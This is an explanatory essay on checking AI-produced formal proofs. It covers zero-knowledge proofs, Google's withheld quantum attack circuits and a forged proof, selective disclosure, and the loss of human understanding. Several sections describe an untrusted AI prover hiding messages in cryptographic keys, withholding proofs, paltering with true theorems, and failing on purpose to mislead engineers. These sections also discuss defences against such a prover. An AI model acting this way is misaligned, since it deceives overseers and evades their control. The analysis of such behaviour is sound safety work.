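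Turning a long Lean proof into a map would be far too slow, so practical systems instead turn each step of the checking program into arithmetic and prove that all the steps are correct. zkPi, which Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented in 2024, applies this approach to Lean. The theorem is public, the proof term stays secret, and the zero-knowledge proof shows that the term passes a type checker for Lean's logic. People still have to read the theorem and its definitions, as they would with an ordinary Lean proof.

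### Proving a software flaw

Cuéllar and colleagues built Cheesecloth to prove that real programs contain flaws. The analyst supplies the program's public source code and a secret input that exploits the flaw. Cheesecloth translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary processor. It then produces a set of calculations that give the correct result only if the secret input leads to a valid run of the program in which the flaw occurs.

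They tested it on three flaws that were already public and had fixes, using a computer with 128 processor cores.

| Program | Flaw | Steps in the run | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, which converts images for a games console | Writes outside its allotted memory | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | Writes outside its allotted memory | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
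| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | Leaks other users' data (Heartbleed) | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL proof covered about ten steps of the program per second, while an ordinary processor runs billions. Still, a day and a half is a tolerable wait for a vendor who has to decide whether a warning is real. These figures date from 2023, so newer systems may be faster.

Heartbleed is named after the "heartbeat" messages computers exchange to confirm they are still connected. An attacker could send a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. The zero-knowledge proof revealed the types of instruction used and an upper limit on the number of steps, but did not directly show that heartbeat messages were involved in the leak.

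The verifier also had to know what counted as a leak. Cuéllar and colleagues marked where passwords enter OpenSSL and where data leaves for the network, and they designed the marks so that someone who understood the data could confirm they were right. Pollack's question applies here too, because a verifier who doesn't check the marks could accept a valid proof that OpenSSL "leaks" something that was never secret.

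### A verdict that outsiders can check

Outsiders who see only a one-bit output have to trust whoever ran the checker, because the proof no longer exists. A zero-knowledge proof lets them check the verdict themselves while the underlying proof stays secret.

Cheesecloth's tests used a live exchange, like the envelope game, that convinces only the verifier who takes part. This can be an advantage, since an analyst could convince a vendor without giving it evidence that would convince anyone else. To convince the public, the prover needs a file that anyone can check later. It can make one by computing the verifier's questions from its own sealed data with a hash function, which turns data into an unpredictable fingerprint. If the prover changes the data to suit the questions, the questions change too. Cryptographers call this method the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.

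The term "zero knowledge" can give a false sense of safety when the prover is an untrusted AI system. The property prevents the verifier from extracting an honest prover's secret, but it doesn't stop a dishonest prover from sending a message. In a common design, the prover opens a digital envelope by revealing the random key that locked it, which is often 128 bits long. A hostile prover could choose keys that spell out text. The two keys from a single round would hold 256 bits, enough for "The plant can run unsupervised."

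To prevent this, the AI system could hand its ordinary proof to a trusted program, which would choose all the random numbers, produce the zero-knowledge proof and delete the original. Outsiders would have to rely on that program to keep the original proof secret and block any messages from the AI, but not to ensure that the theorem is true.

### The attack circuits that Google withheld

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a result it considered dangerous. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer computing resources than earlier methods need. Bitcoin and Ethereum use this cryptography to confirm that a payment comes from the owner of the money. No existing quantum computer is powerful enough to carry out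 the attack.

One version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes). Another needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could carry out the attack in minutes.

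Google published these totals but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that the company had engaged with the US government beforehand, and they urged other research teams to follow its example. They wanted to persuade cryptocurrency users to move to safer cryptography without giving attackers a plan. They also thought that publishing figures without evidence could do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence.

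The zero-knowledge proof covers point addition, the most expensive building block of the attack. Google wrote a public program that does the following:

1. It reads the secret circuit and publishes a hash of it, so that Google can't later substitute a different one.
2. It uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every test input and stops with an error if an answer is wrong.
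4. It counts the qubits and operations, and confirms that they are within the published limits.

Google ran this program on a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, everyone can confirm that the program produced 5, but nobody can tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

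A circuit that failed on more than 1 per cent of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The tests don't establish that the circuit is right for every input, but the attack tolerates occasional errors. Anyone can calculate the attack's total gate count from public figures. The version with fewer qubits uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates for each point addition. Looking up values in a table adds about 0.2 million, and the attack repeats both steps 28 times. The total is about 81 million, within the 90 million that Google announced.

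Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the proof reveals two features of their design, both common in earlier work. They also note the irony that the zero-knowledge proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge it.

### A forged proof

In April 2026 Trail of Bits published a forged proof that passed Google's original verification code. The proof appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but the real circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates. One flaw in Google's program let operations run without being counted. Another let the circuit erase information in a way that quantum mechanics forbids.

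The cryptography had correctly proved that Google's program accepted a secret circuit, but the program should have rejected the circuit. Google fixed the flaws, and Trail of Bits said that Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

Outsiders therefore no longer have to take Google's word about the circuit, but they have to trust the program that tested it, the compiler and the proof system. Trail of Bits describes this as moving trust from one place to another. It was able to find the flaws because Google had made the program public. Other researchers are trying to reduce the risk of such flaws with formal verification. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026), for example, presents a Lean tactic for reasoning about the unusual arithmetic that zero-knowledge systems use. That would help with errors in the translation into arithmetic, but someone would also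 have to specify what Google's program should reject.

### How long the secret lasted

Others soon matched the hidden circuits. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published circuits that use about 1.5 per cent more qubits and slightly fewer Toffoli gates than Google's, along with the code to build them. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, a post on a consultant's blog, counts 63 days between Google's paper and Schrottenloher's.

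*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later open competition in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved a point-addition circuit, posting each advance on a public leaderboard. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. It fell by 86 per cent by 26 July and ended up at less than half of Google's. The competition's task was somewhat easier because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, so Long and colleagues also built a version suited to the full attack. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both this paper and Google's.

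| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | At most 1,175 | At most 2.7 million | No |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | At most 1,425 | At most 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, version for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

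The last circuit gave the right answer on 99.8 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. Long and colleagues don't claim to have strictly beaten Google, because the teams count resources and test correctness differently. They repeat this caution in a follow-up paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), which tests three circuits on 100,000 new inputs.

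Craig Gidney, a co-author of Google's paper, decided that the experiment had been a mistake. He wrote on his blog that the benefits were negligible and the drawbacks many, and concluded, "We should just publish openly."

According to Ivezic, Gidney thought the secrecy had drawn more attention to the problem than open publication would have. Bostrom had warned of this in 2011, noting that secrets are especially alluring and that censoring a book often gains it more readers.

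Gidney also thought that knowing a solution exists is useful in itself. He cited the mathematician George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Bostrom similarly argues that showing a nuclear bomb was possible made others more likely to succeed in building one. A zero-knowledge proof makes this hazard worse than a rumour would, because competitors can be sure their effort won't be wasted. They also learned from Google's proof how many qubits and gates to aim for.

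Gidney's last objection was that the proof identifies someone who knows the secret, so a violent adversary would know whom to threaten. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard. The hazard would matter much more if a quantum computer capable of the attack already existed.

It is hard to tell how much Google's announcement helped Schrottenloher. He had already worked on reducing the number of qubits for the same attack, and Ivezic reports that Google's team had published its key technique in an October 2025 paper. Somebody might have combined the two without any announcement. But Schrottenloher presents his circuits as a match for Google's, so the published totals at least gave him a target.

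### When hiding the proof is worthwhile

A zero-knowledge proof can't make a dangerous statement safe. If an analyst proves to the public that a particular pacemaker has a flaw that strangers can exploit by radio, attackers learn which device to study even though they never see the exploit. The analyst could prove it privately to the manufacturer instead, or make the public statement vaguer. "At least one pacemaker on this list of fifty has such a flaw" gives attackers less information, but also makes it harder for patients to protect themselves.

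Hiding the certificate also prevents honest people from learning from it. Engineers may need the details of a flaw to find similar mistakes in their own programs. Trail of Bits therefore argues that zero-knowledge proofs can show how important a fix is but can't replace eventual disclosure.

The technique is most promising when the secret has to last only a short time. Trail of Bits says current best practice is to wait 30 days after a fix is available before publishing full details. If Google's 63 days are any guide, a zero-knowledge proof could cover that period for a flaw whose vendor responds quickly. But other flaws may be much easier to rediscover than Google's circuits. Two months was also far too short for cryptocurrencies to replace their cryptography, a change Google aims to complete in its own systems by 2029.

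## Influence through the choice of which truths to prove

Even if people learn only the verdict on a proof, the prover can still affect what they believe by choosing to prove some true statements and withhold proofs of others.

Suppose engineers have designed a new plant controller and want to know which of ten desirable properties it has. They have written each property as a formal statement, so the prover can't change the wording. Before the prover starts, they think each property has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the others. The prover returns valid proofs of three properties and reports "no proof found" for the other seven. How many of the ten should the engineers expect to hold?

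The prover tried all ten properties, so its failures are evidence as well as its successes. An engineer who ignores the selection leaves each of the other seven at one half and expects 3 + 7 × ½ = 6.5 properties to hold. That would be correct if somebody had picked three properties at random, the prover had tried only those, and all three had turned out to be true.

### Treating silence as bad news

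*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) studies a similar problem in economics, in which a seller can keep quiet but can't lie, because buyers can check every claim after the sale. If a box that holds up to 100 apples is labelled "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label gives no number, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well state the exact number.

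In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides, Smith uses students' grades to show how this happens. Grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and students decide whether to show theirs to employers. If only those above 3.8 do so, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and more students want to show their grades. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until everyone has disclosed.

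Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended the argument to a salesman who knows many facts about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any. He proved that if the buyer and the salesman each respond sensibly to the other, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, and the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. An engineer who reasons like this buyer assumes that all seven unproved properties fail and expects only the three proved ones to hold.

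This scepticism works because the buyer knows that Milgrom's salesman, who earns a commission, always wants to sell more. A prover might instead aim to make the engineers scrap a good design. If all ten properties held, it could prove three and withhold the rest, and sceptical engineers would wrongly conclude that the other seven failed.

The argument also assumes that disclosure takes no money, time or effort. Smith shows that if it takes any of these, the unravelling stops early. If sending a transcript is as bad for a student as losing 0.2 grade points, those below 2.4 stay silent. Proofs can take days of computing, so an honest prover on a limited budget may leave some true properties unproved.

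Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and showed that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. Suppose the engineers have time to consider only three theorems, and the prover submits three whenever it can. Three proofs then show only that at least three properties hold. Ten coin tosses that include at least three heads have about 5.2 heads on average, so the engineers should expect about 5.2 properties to hold, rather than only 3.

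### When there may be nothing to report

Milgrom noted that his main result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why company managers withhold news that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of his answers, as Smith presents it, is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, and a manager without news can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers with none.

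Suppose half the students in the example have no transcript and can't prove that they don't. Employers will then treat a silent student as having a grade of about 2.83, and anyone with a lower grade will stay silent. Even if only one student in ten lacks a transcript, employers will assume a grade of about 2.48, and nearly a quarter of the students with transcripts will hide them.

"No proof found" is an example of Dye's case, because a prover can show people a proof but can't show them that it has none. The engineers see the same message whether the property is false, true but too hard to prove, or true but impossible to prove from the permitted axioms, and also if the prover has a proof and is withholding it.

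Suppose an engineer thinks that every property that holds is provable, and that an honest prover misses half of them. Among 200 properties like these, about 100 hold. The prover proves 50 of those, and the other 50 are among the 150 it leaves unproved. An unproved property therefore has a one-in-three chance of holding, and the engineer expects 3 + 7 × ⅓, or about 5.3, of the ten to hold. More generally, if the prover misses a share *m* of the properties that hold, an unproved property holds with probability *m*/(1 + *m*).

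| What the engineer assumes | Chance that an unproved property holds | Properties expected to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Silence says nothing about the property | 1/2 | 6.5 |
| The prover misses half of those that hold | 1/3 | 5.3 |
| The prover misses one in ten of those that hold | 1/11 | 3.6 |
| The prover misses none | 0 | 3 |

All four engineers have the same three proofs. They disagree only about how often the prover fails, which the proofs don't show. A prover could also influence their estimates of its failure rate by deliberately failing at earlier tasks. Engineers who then believed it missed half of the provable properties would expect 5.3 properties to hold, even if it had found every possible proof and the true number was three.

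The engineers can reduce the ambiguity by asking for a proof or a counterexample for each property. If "the output never exceeds 100" is false, the prover can submit an input that produces a larger output. An honest prover that finds half of the proofs and half of the counterexamples will be silent equally often about true and false properties, so its silence leaves the chance that a property is true at one half. A prover biased toward getting the design approved can still withhold every counterexample, which brings that chance back to one third. But anyone who later finds a simple counterexample will have reason to ask why the prover missed it.

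### Supplying an interpretation

The prover may also tell the engineers how to interpret its results. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory of persuaders who offer people an interpretation of data they already have. In the theory, people find an interpretation more convincing if it explains the data better. But the interpretations that fit best tend to change people's beliefs least, so a persuader has to compromise between fitting the data and changing beliefs.

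Suppose the engineers first assume that the prover finds every proof that exists. The prover then adds a note giving a lower success rate. The table shows the probability of finding exactly three proofs at each rate.

| Share of available proofs the prover finds | Chance of exactly three proofs | Properties expected to hold |
|---|---|---|
| All (the engineers' starting assumption) | 12% | 3 |
| 60 per cent | 27% | 5 |
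| 20 per cent | 6% | 6.1 |

A note claiming that the prover finds 20 per cent of proofs would improve the design's reputation most, but the engineers would reject it because it explains the three proofs less well than their starting assumption does. They would accept a claim of 60 per cent, which explains the proofs better, and would then expect two more properties to hold. They would do so even if the prover had found every proof and the design had fewer good properties than they had hoped. In the 2019 version of their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam noted that people often come to accept a wrong account in this way.

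The note could also be true and useful. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on a person's welfare into two parts. The information part is the effect of moving from the person's original account to the true one, and the framing part is the effect of moving from the true account to the persuader's. If the prover does find 60 per cent of the available proofs, the note corrects a mistake and the framing part is zero.

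Hearing from rival persuaders doesn't necessarily help. According to the theory, competition favours accounts that fit the data so well that people hardly change their minds, and the data lose much of their value as evidence. The theory also predicts that someone trying to persuade several people will do better by sending each a tailored private message. A prover could blame a short time limit when writing to the engineers and a difficult specification when writing to their manager. Requiring it to send everyone the same note would prevent this.

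In *Tailored Stories*, Aina considers a persuader who must offer interpretations without knowing what people will observe. A prover's documentation could include such interpretations, for example that many proofs mean the design is excellent and few proofs mean the time limit was short. Either result would then seem to favour the design.

These are mathematical theories, and real engineers may not choose the account that fits best. Engineers can also defend themselves simply by measuring the prover's success rate on problems with known answers before they read its note. A prover that expected the test could still fail some problems on purpose.

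### Withheld proofs and the next question

So far the engineers have had a fixed list of properties. In practice, people often ask a different question when a proof fails. Suppose the engineers ask whether design A meets their specification, and plan to ask about B and then C if they get no proof. All three designs meet it, but C also has a feature that the specification doesn't mention and that serves the prover's goals. The prover withholds its proofs for A and B, then proves that C meets the specification. The engineers build C, and every verdict they received was correct.

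*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this "strategic non-cooperation" and considers it a potentially fatal obstacle to using an untrusted AI system safely. Limiting the output to one bit and fixing the time of the answer don't remove it, because any system that can fail to find a proof can also pretend to fail. Using a new AI system for each question may not solve the problem either, because the systems might all settle on the same plan without communicating, as Christiano's genies could.

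The post suggests that people stop using an AI system that seems to be withholding answers, or modify it to be more cooperative. They could also give problems of different estimated difficulty to different AI systems and look for suspicious failures. The post concedes that this isn't completely safe as long as people can't reliably predict how hard a question is.

People can test whether a prover is withholding proofs by mixing in problems they already know it can solve. If it withholds a random 5 per cent of the answers it finds, 60 such problems give people about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But a prover that withholds only the proofs of a few important results will pass all 60, unless the test problems look equally important.

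Using several provers helps if they fail independently. If each of three provers misses half of the properties that hold, all three will miss only one in eight. If together they still prove only three properties, the engineers should expect about 3.8 to hold, instead of the 5.3 they would expect with one prover. Three copies of the same model might miss or withhold the same proofs, and then the extra copies would add nothing.

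Later events can also expose a prover that withheld a proof. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe a similar case in companies. After investors learn bad news from another source, managers release information showing that things aren't as bad as people feared, which suggests that they had it all along. Engineers could try something similar by ruling out C and asking about A again. A sudden proof would be suspicious but not conclusive, since a prover sometimes finds a proof only on its second attempt.

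The post's other reply is to decide in advance which question to ask after each possible answer. The prover can still withhold proofs, but people can examine every outcome that withholding could produce. Suppose the engineers list ten designs and agree to build the first one for which a proof arrives. The eleven possible outcomes are building one of the ten designs or building nothing. The engineers can study all ten designs beforehand and remove any that they would regret building. The prover can then at most choose among designs they have already accepted, or make them build nothing.

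I find this more reassuring than trying to detect withheld proofs, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the prover is able to prove.

Fixing the questions in advance reduces flexibility. According to the post, this could be a severe handicap if people can't think of a good enough plan on their own. Engineers comparing ten finished designs can choose their questions in advance, but mathematicians often don't know what to ask next until they have seen the previous answer.

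People also need to choose for themselves which questions the prover answers. Suppose that one design in five is safe, and the engineers approve any design with at least an even chance of being safe. Without more evidence, they approve none. The prover then offers to check designs for a property that every safe design has, along with a quarter of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 designs, 20 safe and 20 unsafe ones have it. If the prover proves the property whenever it holds, a proof raises the chance of safety to one half, and the engineers approve all 40. Their reasoning is correct, but they approve 20 unsafe designs because the prover chose a weak property. With a property that only safe designs have, they would have approved only safe designs.

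### Can true statements manipulate?

Those engineers could know exactly why the prover chose that property and still approve the 40 designs. Under the test introduced earlier, manipulation stops working once a person sees how it works, so the prover has influenced them without manipulating them. But the engineer who expected 6.5 properties to hold would lower that estimate as soon as they understood that the prover tried all ten, so a prover that relied on the engineer overlooking this was being manipulative.

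Philosophers disagree about such cases partly because they disagree about what makes influence manipulative. If manipulation has to bypass a person's reasoning, showing the engineer three true theorems doesn't seem to qualify, because the engineer thought about them before drawing a conclusion and could have asked about the other seven. Defenders of this view can add that every speaker has to leave things out, so selection alone can't be manipulation.

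If manipulation means deliberately leading someone into a mistake, a prover can manipulate an engineer with true theorems. A prover that picks three theorems to make a bad design look good is trying to create the same false belief that a lie would. This is different from leaving out facts the engineer doesn't need, because the missing facts would correct the engineer's mistake. This seems the better view of a prover that plans its selection. It is harder to apply to one that learned in training that favourable results earn approval, since it may have no plan to deceive anyone. The safeguards shouldn't depend on knowing what the prover intended, because the engineer is misled either way.

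*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), a psychological study of how people judge this kind of deception, defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It opens with President Clinton's 1998 statement about Monica Lewinsky that "there is not a sexual relationship", which was literally true because the relationship had ended months before. Paltering differs from lying by omission, which is merely failing to mention a relevant fact. A prover that leaves seven properties out of its report resembles someone lying by omission. It is paltering if it also announces "three safety properties formally verified" to suggest that the whole design is safe.

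Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments that focused on negotiation. Negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied, and tended to gain more than those who told the truth. But they were also more likely to end up without a deal, and their reputations suffered if the other side found out. Time reports that the research involved more than 1,750 people, and that more than half of the executives in one study admitted to paltering.

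People who paltered thought it more ethical than lying because what they had said was true, but the people they misled judged it about as harshly as a lie. This split resembles the philosophical disagreement but can't settle it, since each side had an interest in its own answer.

Francesca Gino co-wrote this paper, and other researchers have disputed the data in some of her other papers. Three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for the second pilot study, according to *Living #49*, the Many Co-Authors page on who collected this paper's data. The fourth says he doesn't know. If the three are right, the six main experiments don't depend on data she collected.

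People judged paltering especially harshly when it came in reply to a direct question. Rogers and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that simulated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who didn't ask directly about faults never learned about the drive. Direct questions made sellers much more likely to tell the truth, although some still lied.

Engineers can likewise ask a prover which properties it tried to prove, how long it spent on each, and whether it found any counterexamples. No proof checker can confirm all of the answers, but the engineers can compare them with a trusted record of the computing time and with other provers' results. Many of the human sellers in the experiment would apparently keep quiet about a fault but not lie about it. An AI system may not be as reluctant to lie, so its developers would need to test how it responds to direct questions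 when it has something to hide.

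## Explanations the prover did not write

People can protect themselves from a prover's explanations by refusing to read them, but then they don't learn why the theorem is true. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis described this loss in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which argued against the formal verification of software. They imagined a programmer who gives a program to an automatic verifier and gets back a very long proof and the word "VERIFIED". Even if the verifier made no mistake, the programmer doesn't know the limits within which the program works or what it does outside them. The operator in the plant example has the same problem at `t` = 51.

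De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued mainly that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They thought nobody would do this with long, dull proofs about programs.

This is now a weaker argument about correctness, because a proof assistant's kernel can check every line of a dull proof, while colleagues sometimes miss serious mistakes. Granville's *Accepted Proofs* (2023) discusses "proofs" that mathematicians accepted but that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) holds that machine-checked formalisation, not prose, guarantees the correctness of proofs discovered by AI. It cites a Google DeepMind review in which only 6.5 per cent of 200 AI-generated solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were "meaningfully correct".

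Colleagues who read a proof also learn from it. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians want understanding more than a collection of answers. As a warning, he described his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He had proved theorems faster than other people could absorb them, and many of those people left the field. In his next big project, he put much more effort into explaining the background.

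In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue that a correct proof can still be worthless to mathematicians if the theorem is trivial or concerns objects unconnected to the rest of mathematics. They think proof is valuable mostly for what people do while looking for one, such as framing definitions and developing techniques. They recount a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav (1999), in which an oracle rules on the truth of any mathematical proposition. Rav thought this would doom mathematics, because new methods and concepts come from the search for proofs. They also cite Kenny Easwaran's idea that a proof should be transferable, meaning readers can use it to reach the conclusion themselves without taking the author's word for it.

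A one-bit output is a limited version of Rav's oracle, and it gives readers nothing they can apply to other problems. Rav also assumed that automated provers can't have new ideas, which looks doubtful now that mathematicians have used OpenAI's non-sofic construction to build new examples. But those mathematicians had a manuscript to learn from, and a one-bit output would not have helped them.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) calls results of this kind "verified but rootless". Anyone can check them, but no human has the working familiarity needed to teach them, extend them or judge their importance. One of the paper's examples is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when maps built from polynomials can be reversed. Its discoverers used an AI model called Fable and announced it in July 2026. A brief calculation confirms it, but the mathematician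 Terence Tao observed that it looks like a "massive miracle" when presented this way, and he wrote a "digestion" of it as an exercise for himself.

Chuma and colleagues also report Tao's wider worry that people who get results by prompting an AI often can't answer questions about them or give talks, which leads to fewer seminars and collaborations. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational math videos, wrote that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem." These are the impressions of well-placed observers, and the paper includes no count of how many seminars have been lost. Chuma and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on a computer memory they designed, but the problem they describe doesn't depend on it.

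### When a verdict is enough

Suppose engineers want a faster sorting routine. They specify that the output must contain the same items as the input, in increasing order. If an AI system writes a routine and the kernel confirms that it meets this specification, the engineers don't have to understand the proof, but they should make sure the specification covers everything they care about, including how much memory the routine uses and whether it may contact the internet.

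| Use | What people need besides the verdict |
|---|---|
| Installing a sorting routine that meets an agreed specification | The routine itself |
| Using a lemma inside a larger formal proof | The formal statement of the lemma |
| Operating a plant with a verified controller | The conditions under which the theorem applies |
| Changing that controller a year later | The reasons the proof works, and which steps the change would break |
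| Research mathematics | The ideas, methods and definitions in the proof |

A commenter on *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* objected that a verdict that a design exists doesn't supply the design. The author replied that interactive proofs would let people extract a complete design through a series of yes-or-no questions. A design a million bits long would take roughly a million questions, and the engineers would then have a working design without knowing why it works.

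The same post refers to the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky argues there that when people propose using AI only for some safe task, the task usually does nothing to stop another developer from building a dangerous system a few months later. By that standard, a verified sorting routine is useless, as is almost everything else engineers make. His claim is much weaker as a general rule about safe outputs, because a hospital that replaces faulty software with verified software benefits even if the world is no safer from other people's AI.

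Still, a safe verdict is not enough for the uses in the last two rows of the table. They also require an explanation that the prover did not write.

### A second writer

The simplest way is to give the stripped proof to someone else:

1. A program removes the prover's prose, comments and chosen names.
2. A person works out what the formal statement and its definitions mean.
3. A writer who has never seen the prover's prose turns the proof into ordinary mathematics and chooses new names.
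4. A different person or system compares the explanation with the formal proof.
5. Readers receive the explanation with a link from each claim to the formal statement behind it.

The writer in step 3 can be a person or another AI system. *AIProver* (2026) explains that translating a formal proof into ordinary language is easier than the reverse, because the proof already contains every condition and names every fact it uses. Someone translating ordinary mathematics into Lean has to guess what the author left out, such as whether a set may be empty, and gets no signal if the guess is wrong. According to *AIProver*, translations out of a formal language mostly fail by omitting something or departing from the original wording. A judge can catch both errors by comparing the two texts, and the system used a separate AI model as its judge.

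Omissions can still be serious. If a writer explaining the plant theorem leaves out `t ≤ 50`, someone could get hurt. The judge therefore needs to compare the explanation's conditions with the theorem's before considering the elegance of the proof.

Translating from the formal proof can also correct mistakes in an earlier explanation. Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) found this by accident in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*. The problem is about pairing whole numbers with their multiples in an interval, using each multiple only once. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 Pro, drafted a proof, and Aristotle, a theorem prover made by the company Harmonic, turned it into 1,116 lines of Lean. The three mathematicians noticed a gap in ChatGPT's draft only after Lean had accepted Aristotle's version. One step must assign each number a different pair of its multiples,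 one from each half of the interval, but ChatGPT's rule sometimes gave two numbers the same pair.

To find out why, they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked. The original rule could give two numbers the same multiples. If the two halves of the interval meet at 15, for example, it gives each number its nearest multiples on either side of 15, so 3 and 6 both get 12 and 18. Aristotle's rule gives 3 the multiples 9 and 21 instead, and leaves 6 with 12 and 18.

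Publishing ChatGPT's draft beside the Lean file would have shown readers a wrong argument next to a valid certificate, as in the factorisation example of Bastounis and colleagues. People wrote all the prose in the published paper and cut the proofs to about half their original length. A tick marks each statement that has a proof in Lean, so readers can tell which claims the certificate covers.

Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated another of Aristotle's Lean proofs and added a table that matches each lemma in the text with its counterpart in the Lean file. He kept a lemma that his version never uses, because the Lean file relies on it. The translation helped people do more mathematics. AI systems solved two related problems within days, and Sothanaphan extracted a general theorem that covers all three. Participants in an online forum also contacted Carl Pomerance,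 who extended similar methods he had published in 2015 to reach comparable results.

However, the writer was not independent of the prover. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the informal argument that Aristotle formalised, and ChatGPT wrote much of the text of the translation. Sothanaphan discloses this and says that he checked everything by hand, to the standard he would want before sending his own work to a journal. If ChatGPT had favoured an argument from a related model, nothing in the process except his checking would have stopped it.

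*On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, 2026) describes an order of work that is a good model for other projects. The notebook is a long-running collection of open problems in group theory, and the prover Aristotle solved eight of them in Lean. Prose versions of the proofs followed, and the editors, the people who had proposed the problems and other reviewers received both the Lean and prose versions. The prose was polished only after they had accepted a solution. But van Doorn and colleagues improved the Lean code and its documentation partly with Aristotle's help. Anyone who wanted to keep the prover's words away from readers would have to give that job to someone else too.

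A second writer can't undo the prover's choice of proof. If the prover submits a needlessly tangled argument, an accurate explanation will also be tangled, and the writer may give up. Length alone could make the writer give up. The three formal developments in *LeanMarathon* run from about 4,000 to 14,600 lines, and a writer would have to decide which of those lines contain an idea.

### Sentences built by fixed rules

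If an AI system other than the prover writes the explanation, people have to worry about that system's motives and mistakes too. A program that builds sentences by fixed rules avoids much of this problem, because people can read the rules. Mohan Ganesalingam and Timothy Gowers described such a program in *A fully automatic theorem prover with human-style output* (2017). The program proves simple theorems using the kinds of steps a person would write down, then uses fixed rules to turn them into English.

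In 2013, Gowers tested a theorem-proving program's writing on readers of his blog. He showed them several short proofs, each in three versions, one each by an undergraduate, a doctoral student and the program. He first asked for opinions of the writing without mentioning a program. When he later told readers about the program and asked which versions it had written, many guessed wrong. The test shows that rule-generated proofs can pass for human writing. It did not measure whether readers understood the mathematics better, and the theorems were easy ones that the program had proved in a readable way from the start.

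For the stripped plant theorem, a few simple rules could produce this:

> Let x1 be a natural number that is at most 50. By the definition of f1, we have to show that 2 × x1 is at most 100. This follows by arithmetic.

The program can't add that the plant may run unsupervised, because none of its rules produces a sentence about plants. It also can't explain why the theorem matters. For a proof with 5,000 steps, it would write 5,000 rule-generated sentences.

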